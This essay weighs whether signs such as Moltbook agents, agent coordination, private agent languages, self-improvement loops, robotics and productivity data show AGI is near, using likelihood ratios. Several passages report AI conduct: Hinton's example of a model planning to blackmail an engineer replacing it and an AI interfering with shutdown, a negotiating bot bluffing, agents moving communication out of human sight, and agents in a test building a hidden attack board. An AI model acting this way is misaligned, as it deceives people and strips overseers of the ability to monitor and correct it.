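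The agents on Moltbook did not develop much over time. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, analysed 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June. They found that each agent's output became less varied and the agents became slightly more alike, though a minority stayed original. In interviews and a survey, the owners of these original agents often said they gave them unusual material and revised it when the agents began to repeat themselves. The study cannot prove that this caused the originality, but it suggests that much of what was new on Moltbook came from people.

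Moltbook was therefore very weak evidence that AGI was near. A site with the same software, instructions and curious owners would have looked much the same if AGI were decades away, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Ant colonies and trading programs

A group can coordinate even if neither its members nor the group as a whole has general intelligence. Ants of many species find short routes to food without any ant comparing the routes. Each ant leaves a scent trail as it walks, and others tend to follow the stronger trail. Ants on a shorter route return sooner, so its scent builds up faster and attracts still more ants. The colony solves a problem that no single ant could, but it can apply this ability to little beyond finding food, building a nest and defending it.

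Trading programs coordinate through prices. When one program receives news of a poor harvest and buys wheat, the price rises, and programs without that news adjust within a fraction of a second. Together they combine information that no single program has, but even as a group they can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. They can also fail together. In May 2010, automated selling helped cause a plunge in US share prices that began and largely reversed in well under an hour.

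Tomašev and colleagues' proposed test for patchwork AGI requires a group to routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, and to do so across a wide range of cognitive work. The ants and the trading programs meet the first requirement but not the second. Evolution fixed the ants' rules and programmers fixed the trading programs' rules, and neither group can work out a new way to organise itself for a new kind of job.

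### Which coordination would be informative

Agents working in a fixed pipeline are almost no evidence that AGI is near, because people organised the work. A lead agent that splits up an unfamiliar job is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1, because splitting up the job takes some planning. But tests of single agents on long tasks already measure planning, so counting it again would add little.

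Agents that organise themselves as peers to do work nobody has prepared them for would be a much more informative sign. One could give a group of agents several unrelated projects, such as planning a clinical trial, investigating an accounting fraud and designing a school timetable, with no assigned roles and no human help. As in the test proposed for many copies of one model, experts would grade the results blind, and the group would have to beat the best single agent with the same computing power.

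Suppose there is a 20% chance that a group will pass such a test by the end of 2027 if AGI is within five years, and a 5% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio would be 4, and a pass would raise the estimated probability that AGI is within five years from 20% to 50%. If no group passed, the estimate should fall only to about 17%.

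## Agents communicating in ways people cannot read

People can check how a team of agents divides its work as long as they can read the agents' messages. Eric Schmidt and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that agents may stop using human language. They are worried about losing control of AI, but people can also take reports of machines with a private language as a sign that AI has reached a new level of intelligence.

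### What Schmidt and Hinton warn about

In his TED interview of April 2025, Schmidt asked the audience to imagine that everyone in the room was an agent that took in English and produced English. One of them decides that it would be more efficient to invent a computer language. According to Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI and Future*, he said "the correct answer is unplug you", because people would no longer know what the agents were doing, which might be "really bad or really amazing". By his account, the change would show a loss of human oversight rather than how capable the agents are.

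He had said much the same in a May 2024 interview, Noema's *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*. Once agents communicate and act in ways people do not understand, he said, "That's the limit, in my view." In the Harvard talk that Nikola excerpted, he expected computers to start talking to each other only after AGI, probably in a language that people cannot understand. On that timeline, the language would come too late to be a sign that AGI was near.

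In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton said AI would become "more scary" if systems developed internal languages for talking to each other. Models at the time wrote out their reasoning in English, so people could see when one was planning something terrible, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to replace it. He would not be surprised if models developed their own language for thinking, and people would then have no idea what they were thinking. He also doubts Schmidt's remedy of switching the AI off, because an AI smarter than people could talk the staff out of it or interfere with the switch.

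### Facebook's negotiating bots

The most famous case of bots inventing a language comes from a 2017 experiment at Facebook. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained bots to divide a few books, hats and balls between them. The whole set was worth 10 points to each bot, but the bots valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. Training had three steps:

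1. A bot learned to imitate people from 5,808 negotiations between paid volunteers.
2. It then negotiated with another bot. Each scored the value of the items it got, or zero if they did not agree on a deal.
3. A program adjusted the bot's parameters to make the wording that had led to good scores more likely.

When the researchers let both bots change in the third step, the bots drifted away from English. Their scores depended only on the deal, so they got no reward for using normal sentences. If one bot happened to repeat a word and the other responded well, training strengthened both habits.

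One bot produced the line "Balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explaining that a bot might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives a similar example, in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant that the speaker wanted three items and the other bot could have the rest.

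Lewis and colleagues made two changes to keep the bots using English. They stopped updating one bot after it had learned to imitate people, so its partner had to use wording that worked on a bot trained only on human conversation. They also added one round of imitating people after every four rounds of training to score points.

Facebook's team wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots drifted from English. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm, but Lewis told Snopes that "there was no panic" and that the project had continued. Quartz reports that Facebook then built a bot that worked in English.

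Kevin Warwick, a professor of robotics, called the bots' language "an incredibly important milestone" in IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment*. His reason was that nobody knew what the bots were saying, which could be lethal in a military robot. That is a reason to worry about control, but it doesn't show that the bots were intelligent. They were tiny by today's standards, with layers of only 64 to 256 units, and could only haggle over three kinds of object. *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, judged that they were almost certainly not intelligent in the general sense.

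The bots that kept to English showed the cleverest behaviour. In one negotiation with a person, only the two hats were worth points to the bot, but it began by asking for everything except the ball. The person could read every word but did not know which items it needed. The bot then gave up four books that were worthless to it, as if this were a concession, and got both hats and all 10 points.

### GibberLink

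In February 2025, a video of two AI voice agents switching from English to electronic chirps went viral. It looked much like the scenario that Schmidt described two months later. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had built the system, GibberLink, at a London hackathon run by the voice AI company ElevenLabs.

ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* explains that one agent was told to book a hotel for a wedding and the other to take the booking. Both were also told to switch to sound signals if they believed they were talking to another AI. After the caller said it was an AI agent and the two agreed to switch, each ran a function that ended the voice call and continued the conversation through ggwave, an existing program that sends data as sound.

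People had therefore written both the code and the rule for when to use it. In a Q&A reproduced in a forum post, *Gibberlink*, Starkov answered "Nope!" when asked whether the agents had come up with it themselves. He pointed out that dial-up modems had used similar methods since the 1980s. The messages weren't secret either, because they appeared as text on the devices' screens, and anyone could decode the video's soundtrack with a free website.

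### Codes invented for simple games

Researchers have studied for decades how artificial agents can invent codes, in a field called emergent communication. A simple game shows how little intelligence this takes. A sender program sees a circle or a square and sends the letter x or y. A guesser program sees only the letter and guesses the shape. Both start by choosing at random, and after each correct guess, both become slightly more likely to repeat their choices.

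If x happens to work for circles a few times, the sender uses it for circles more often, and the guesser more often takes it to mean a circle. That leaves y for squares. The two programs end up with a reliable code, although each needs to store only four numbers. Someone who saw only the letters could not tell what they meant.

Small neural networks can invent richer codes. Kahn describes 2017 work by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, then at OpenAI, in which agents had to cooperate to move digital objects. The agents developed signals for which object to move where, though no one had told them to invent a language. The signals were compositional, meaning the agents could combine them as people combine words, but they were only about moving objects in one small game.

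### Shorthand among today's agents

Agents built on large language models start with human language and can drift away from it without further training. The company Emergence ran eight simulated towns with ten identical agents in each, most for 16 days. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reports that the agents coined expressions that nobody asked for or rewarded. In one town, "cold hands" came to mean independent reviewers. In another, "the ledger remembers" was a warning that past actions would count against someone.

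SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) argues that many people misinterpreted this experiment. The agents had compressed English until outsiders could no longer follow it, as people in a close-knit workplace do. Some models did this more than others, according to figures in a Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026).

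| Model family | Messages that human observers could not follow |
|---|---|
| Gemini | Up to about 55% |
| GPT | About 50% |
| Claude | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek | About 20% |
| Qwen and Mistral | Under 5% |

The three families from leading American labs were the hardest to follow, possibly because more capable models invent more shorthand. But ten copies of one model in one town are a very small sample. A few catchy phrases could have spread by chance, and some models write more elaborately than others to begin with.

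Pressure to save time also produces shorthand. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes GlossoGen, a platform for controlled experiments funded by a philanthropy that Schmidt co-founded. In one scenario, an agent with a sick alien has to describe the alien's symptoms to a doctor, who sends back instructions. The alien gets worse the longer they take, so the agents have a reason to shorten their messages.

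Agents can also ask for a secret language without having one. When agents on Moltbook appeared to call for private channels, Kahn said they were probably imitating science fiction and human forum posts. Their training data no doubt also included news coverage of the Facebook experiment. A researcher traced three viral screenshots of such requests and found two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, while the third showed a post that did not exist.

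The most extreme form of unreadable communication uses no words. A language model works internally with long lists of numbers and turns them into text at the end. In "neuralese", agents pass these numbers directly to one another. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents using neuralese finished tasks four times faster than agents using text, and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

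On December 8, 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents were already talking to each other in a language of their own. Scribner notes that Smith did not say which agents were doing this or how common it was. Even if neuralese becomes common, that would not show that AGI is near, because a fourfold gain in speed is reason enough for companies to adopt it.

### Evidence about oversight, not AGI

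Programs that store four numbers, small networks trained to haggle, and agents using a sound code that people supplied can all produce unreadable messages, so such messages would be common whether or not AGI was near. If the chance that some agents use them is 95% when AGI is near and 90% when it isn't (a likelihood ratio of about 1.06), seeing them should raise a 20% estimate that AGI is near to only about 21%.

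Messages that people cannot read matter much more for whether people can still oversee AI. Schmidt Sciences warns that it would be harder to detect agents colluding or cheating, or to work out how a team of agents reached its answer. A person also could not take over a job from an agent halfway through without understanding the earlier messages. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* that investigators can still read and use the reasoning that current models write out, but that it is a weaker check on newer models.

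A better rule than unplugging agents whenever they drop human language would be to stop them when people can neither decode their messages reliably nor check them against the agents' actions. The language rule would be too broad, since it would cover GibberLink, which anyone can decode, and programs that exchange compressed files. It would also miss agents that give ordinary words private meanings. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions to learn what the words have come to mean. This would also help expose lies in plain English, such as the Facebook bot's bluff about the books.

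### When an invented code would mean more

A code that capable agents invent for open-ended work could be better evidence about AGI than a code for a simple game. The agents would have to notice that English was slowing them down, agree on something better, and use it for new problems. The shape-guessing programs do none of this, and only find a code for two shapes by trial and error.

The closest real case came during a cybersecurity test in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schmidt Sciences reports that the agents created a hidden message board, where they shared methods of attack and developed shorthand and conventions for working together. These were capable agents doing difficult work, not networks in a simple game. But the break-in is much stronger evidence of their ability than the shorthand is, and it would have been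 just as impressive if they had coordinated in plain English.

Four questions would help to tell a general code from a narrow one.

| Question | Narrow code | General code |
|---|---|---|
| How do the agents develop it? | Many rounds of training on one task | During the work, without further training |
| What can it describe? | Only things in that task | Unfamiliar problems in other fields |
| How does a new agent learn it? | More training | A short explanation or a few examples |
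| Where does it improve results? | In that task | In many unrelated jobs |

For example, agents could develop a code while planning a wedding and then have to use it to find a fault in a chemical plant. Combining old signals in new ways would not be enough, since the agents in Mordatch and Abbeel's small game could already do that. Researchers would also have to give the same agents the same tasks and amount of computing power but restrict them to plain English. If the agents did equally well in English, the code would add nothing to what their performance on the tasks had already shown.

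Suppose there is a 30% chance that agents will pass such a test by the end of 2027 if AGI is within five years, and a 15% chance if it is not. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise a 20% estimate of the chance of AGI within five years to 33%. Researchers should also run the test on older and weaker models. If those models invented equally good codes, the ratio would fall towards 1.

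## Whether the signs together imply general intelligence

Taken one at a time, none of the signs seen so far deserves a likelihood ratio much above 3. But many people who expect AGI soon treat them as parts of a single argument, which has three premises:

1. AI will soon do nearly all software engineering and AI research.
2. AI that can do this can build AI that does everything else.
3. Nothing outside this loop will hold it back for long.

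If all three are true, AGI is near. Many copies of a model, and agents that coordinate, matter to this argument mainly because they would do the research.

Suppose someone gives the first premise a 70% chance of coming true in time for AGI within five years, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 60% chance if both are true. The chance that AGI arrives this way within five years is then 21%. If they became certain of the first premise, that AI will soon do nearly all AI research, the chance would rise only to 30%. The four signs are mostly evidence about the automation of research, so even overwhelming evidence of them would leave much uncertainty about whether AGI is near.

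### Automating AI research

Richard Socher, who is launching a startup to build self-improving AI, put the case briefly when he told Axios, "AI is code, and AI can code." A better argument is that AI research is being automated sooner than forecast. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that models would need a time horizon of about six months to double the pace of research inside AI companies. If the trend held, models would reach that horizon in early 2028, and broadly human-level AI would follow in 2028 or 2029. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled by October 2026, when the best models' horizons were probably still much shorter than six months.

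The main objection is that AI still lacks research judgement. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers see a large gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort. Anthropic itself thought AI would most likely keep speeding up engineering while people stayed in control of research. But the argument could still hold, because AI could bring AGI much closer even if people kept choosing the research directions.

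### From AI research to everything else

Most of the researchers who built today's models were not doctors or lawyers, yet the models can answer difficult questions about medicine and law. The researchers collected data, found a way to score answers and trained the models to score better. An AI that could do the researchers' job could presumably do the same for any other field. Patel relies on this reasoning when he predicts that automated research would soon lead to expert-level AI in every field.

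The weak point is the scoring, because a program can score mathematics and code but not most other work. A teacher may wait months to find out whether a new course worked, and no program can reliably score a letter of condolence.

Skills learned on verifiable tasks might carry over to other work without further training. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested this by comparing 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by about 2.9 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by about 3.2 points in other fields. They then trained three copies of one small model, each on a different kind of problem. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped much with legal, financial or medical questions.

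Other experiments found more transfer, but mostly between tasks that a program can check. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small model on games raised its algebra results by 21.8%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefited from training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed training on those same kinds of task. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training a much larger model on 1,700 coding tasks improved its results on six other benchmarks, though all six also tested coding.

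Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared two ways of training a small model. They trained one copy on mathematics problems and used a program to check its answers. They trained another on ordinary chat requests and scored its responses with a reward model, a second AI trained on human preferences.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
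| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The mathematics training also improved conversation, but the chat training improved it twice as much and barely reduced performance in mathematics or code. Hu and colleagues also found that skills transferred more easily from loosely structured subjects to mathematics and code than the reverse. This is a problem for the argument, because a loop that runs on automatic checks would train mostly on mathematics and code, whose skills transfer less easily. But nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and transfer may be better in large ones.

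The chat result also shows that training can work with vague feedback, since a reward model can learn what people like. Slow feedback is a harder problem. A reader can choose the better of two chat answers in a minute, so a company can collect millions of these choices. It can't do the same for decisions about which drugs to test in patients, because the outcomes take too long to arrive. If a training method needed 10,000 outcomes and the field produced 100 a year, collecting them would take a century.

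People learn to make such decisions from far fewer cases. Whether AI's skill at AI research would extend to other work therefore depends largely on whether automated researchers can find a training method that needs as few examples as a person does. If they can, it probably would. If progress keeps depending on enormous numbers of checked attempts, AI could become excellent at programming but remain mediocre at running a clinic.

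Tests on real office work suggest that current models are somewhere in between. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. A colleague had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. The two tests differ too much to measure progress between them, but models have clearly learned something about work that no program can check. Models also do worse on METR's judgement tasks than on checkable ones.

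### Obstacles outside the loop

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that once AI has the necessary abilities, regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks are unlikely to delay automation inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She points out that the industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate, and that AI companies can take over the work of slow suppliers. Her argument is persuasive about adoption, but it does not show that AI will gain the missing abilities quickly.

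Physical experiments are the most obvious limit, because greater intelligence does not make cells grow faster. Human scientists have to wait for results too, so an AI that designs experiments as well as a good biologist, and waits just as long, has matched the biologist. Slow experiments limit what AGI could achieve after it arrives more than they delay its arrival, except where AI needs the results as training data.

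**Learning on the job** is a more serious gap. A new employee gets better at a job over months, whereas a released model's parameters normally stay fixed. Cotra named the lack of this kind of learning and of flexible long-term memory as reasons agents still did worse than people on long, open-ended projects. Agents can keep notes, which work well for facts such as a customer's delivery address but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing when a negotiation is about to fail.

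**Perception and reliability** are easier to measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of tasks that most people can do in a minute or two. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions. Without tools, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a group counted only if the model answered all four questions correctly on each of four tries.

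The score has to fall somewhat, because one mistake in 16 answers fails the whole group. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors occurred at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would produce a perfect group about 70% of the time. The actual rate was 92.4%, because the model gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost always gets the rest right, so asking it again would seldom help.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 points on mathematics and symbol tasks, but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

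The results do not show that AI is less reliable than people. Human volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group of four, which is below the best models' single-try scores. If a volunteer had that same chance on every question, independently, they would get all four in a group right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. Kelly and colleagues had also kept only questions that at least three of four volunteers could answer and that some earlier model had failed.

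But people and models tend to fail at different things. The volunteers did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right, but did well at counting objects and reading text in images, where models are weakest. Someone who judges an AI by its logic will therefore overestimate its ability to interpret images. This makes it harder to delegate work to AI, even if its overall error rate is lower than a person's.

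### The robot test

Only some definitions of AGI require physical work, which combines perception, planning and movement. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

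GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Across all the models, however, the robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. The models did well on tasks where the difficult part was working out what to do, but struggled to handle awkward objects.

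A model may not need to control every movement itself. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained to do it. People also leave much of their movement to reflexes and practised routines.

### Are the gaps closing?

The gaps in perception and reliability are closing quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later. On Humanity's First Exam, the share of groups in which the model made at least one mistake fell from 16.6% to 7.6%, and its consistency on vision tasks rose from 74% to 90%. Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 50% to 74% overall between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

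Robot control has improved even faster. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the odds that the best system outscores π0, a robot-control model from 2024. The odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September. Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five tries. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for these robots says he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with cameras and simple grippers.

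Three months is a short period, and Playground sells robot evaluations. It also reports that on real robots, the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per success. In a year, the best model would complete nine in ten if the recent pace held, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years.

Playground's data also help test whether skill at coding leads to other skills. Across 21 language models, those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). This would be expected if coding skill carried over, especially since the models control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding scores predict. Playground believes this is because the companies trained them specifically for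 robots.

If so, progress in robotics supports the idea that AI researchers can build a missing ability once they decide to work on it. It gives less support to the idea that the ability follows automatically from better coding. People presumably made that decision and did much of the work, so this progress is not yet an example of AI developing a missing ability by itself. Robots also give fairly quick feedback, because researchers can see right away whether a dish made it into the rack. There is no comparable evidence that models are catching up in work where the result takes a year to appear.

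### Self-improvement without AGI

All four signs could appear in full without AGI. For example, a company in 2029 might have agents that develop each new model from start to finish. Thousands of copies would divide up the experiments, propose changes and keep those that raise the score on a huge set of automatically checked tasks. Each model would take less time to build than the last and be better at programming, mathematics and chip design.

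A hospital then uses the latest model to manage a ward's staff for six months. The model writes excellent schedules, but in March it repeats a mistake that a nurse explained in January. It never learns which complaints are serious, and two experienced nurses resign. The company's agents cannot easily fix these problems, because their tests include nothing similar and each attempt to measure the problems would take another six months. The company has recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's strict definition, but not AI that matches capable people at nearly all cognitive work.

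Outsiders could check whether a company's self-improvement loop is producing general ability by testing each new generation of models in fields on which the loop does not score them. If the models improve at law, teaching and management about as fast as at programming, the loop is producing general ability. If they don't improve in those other fields, faster self-improvement should do little to shorten estimates of when AGI will arrive.

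### AGI without self-improvement

AGI could also arrive before recursive self-improvement. Most people have general intelligence but could not improve a language model. Suppose that human researchers, with ordinary help from AI, find a method that lets a model learn continually. The model becomes as good as a typical accountant, teacher, lawyer and programmer, and keeps getting better at each job. It would then meet the "Competent" level on Morris and colleagues' scale, and most people would call it AGI.

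The system is also about average as an AI researcher, so a million copies mostly add ideas no better than those researchers already lack the chips to test, and progress does not become self-reinforcing. Governments might also prevent recursive self-improvement by law, with limits like those Altman has asked for.

Someone waiting for self-improvement as the sign of AGI would miss a system that had general intelligence but couldn't improve itself. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* argues that for superintelligence, the label AGI matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself. But for someone who wants to know whether AI can do their job, it matters little whether the AI could have built itself.

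### Rival signs

Because the usual signs say so little about generality, some people look for others. The table compares four.

| Rival sign | When it would probably appear | Could AI without general intelligence produce it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovering general relativity | After AGI, by most definitions | Perhaps, if it is brilliant only at physics | Only if they can inspect the training data |
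| Learning new jobs over months | Before AGI or along with it | Only if the jobs are too similar | Yes, by giving it the jobs |
| A self-sufficient AI population | After AGI | Very unlikely | Partly, by watching factories and robots |
| A boom in productivity | Possibly years after AI becomes capable enough | Yes, if many narrow systems spread widely | Yes, from official statistics |

According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis suggested training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The AI would have to find a new way to describe gravity, as Einstein did. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not test this kind of ability, because mathematicians had already stated that problem precisely and suggested a promising approach.

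But almost no human could pass, so a system could match capable people at everything and still fail. Companies also train modern models on far more text than exists from before 1911, so a system might fail only for lack of data. Suppose the chance that an AI passes by the end of 2027 is 5% if AGI is within five years and 0.25% if it is not. Someone who put the chance of AGI within five years at 20% should then raise it to 83% after a pass, but lower it only to 19% after a failure.

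Hassabis also strongly emphasizes continual learning. He told Big Technology that learning is "almost a defining feature" of AGI, and that "general" means being able to learn in any field. The breadth matters because a spam filter that updates itself every night also learns continually, but only in one field. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he also thinks AI still needs better world models, roughly an internal picture of how the world works.

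A good test would put one system into several unfamiliar jobs for three months and compare its mistakes in the first and last weeks with those of new human employees. This would address one of the main obstacles outside the loop and could give useful warning. Assume a system has a 40% chance of passing by the end of 2027 if AGI is within five years, and a 10% chance if it is not. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise a 20% estimate that AGI is within five years to 50%. A failure would lower it to about 14%.

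In early 2026, Cotra proposed a much more demanding milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", partly because she thinks "AGI" has become too vague. This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, manufacture chips and find new materials when the old ones ran out. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

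Nobody can run that test, and Cotra expects a period when it will be unclear whether the few remaining human workers are still essential. The test would also come too late to warn that AGI is near. It is useful because it can reveal that two people who both say AGI is close expect different things. One may expect robots to run a chip factory alone by 2031, while the other expects a better office assistant. The test also covers physical work, which the share of code written by AI and the speed of research do not measure.

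Productivity is the hardest of these signs for an AI company to fake, because it covers the whole economy and governments measure it. So far, the data show little effect from AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, sees signs that AI is making the American economy more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that the recent rise in productivity growth probably comes from causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment.

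AI's small effect on productivity so far is only weak evidence against AGI being near, because companies take time to learn how to use a new technology. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Furman estimates that perhaps a tenth of companies have found ways to become much more productive with AI. Most have not used it on a large scale, and some have become less productive while they experiment. Fortune (2026) describes a similar delay in the 1990s, when output per worker began growing faster before the broader measure of efficiency did. If effects as small as today's were 90% likely if AGI is within five years and 98% likely if it is not, they would lower a 20% estimate of AGI within five years only to about 19%.

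A large productivity boom would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence. Furman expects productivity growth of about 2.5% a year, which would double output per hour in 28 years, while some people in Silicon Valley imagine 10%, which would double it in about seven. Growth anywhere near 10% would be hard to explain unless AI were doing a wide range of work well, but by then most people would already have noticed this at their own jobs.
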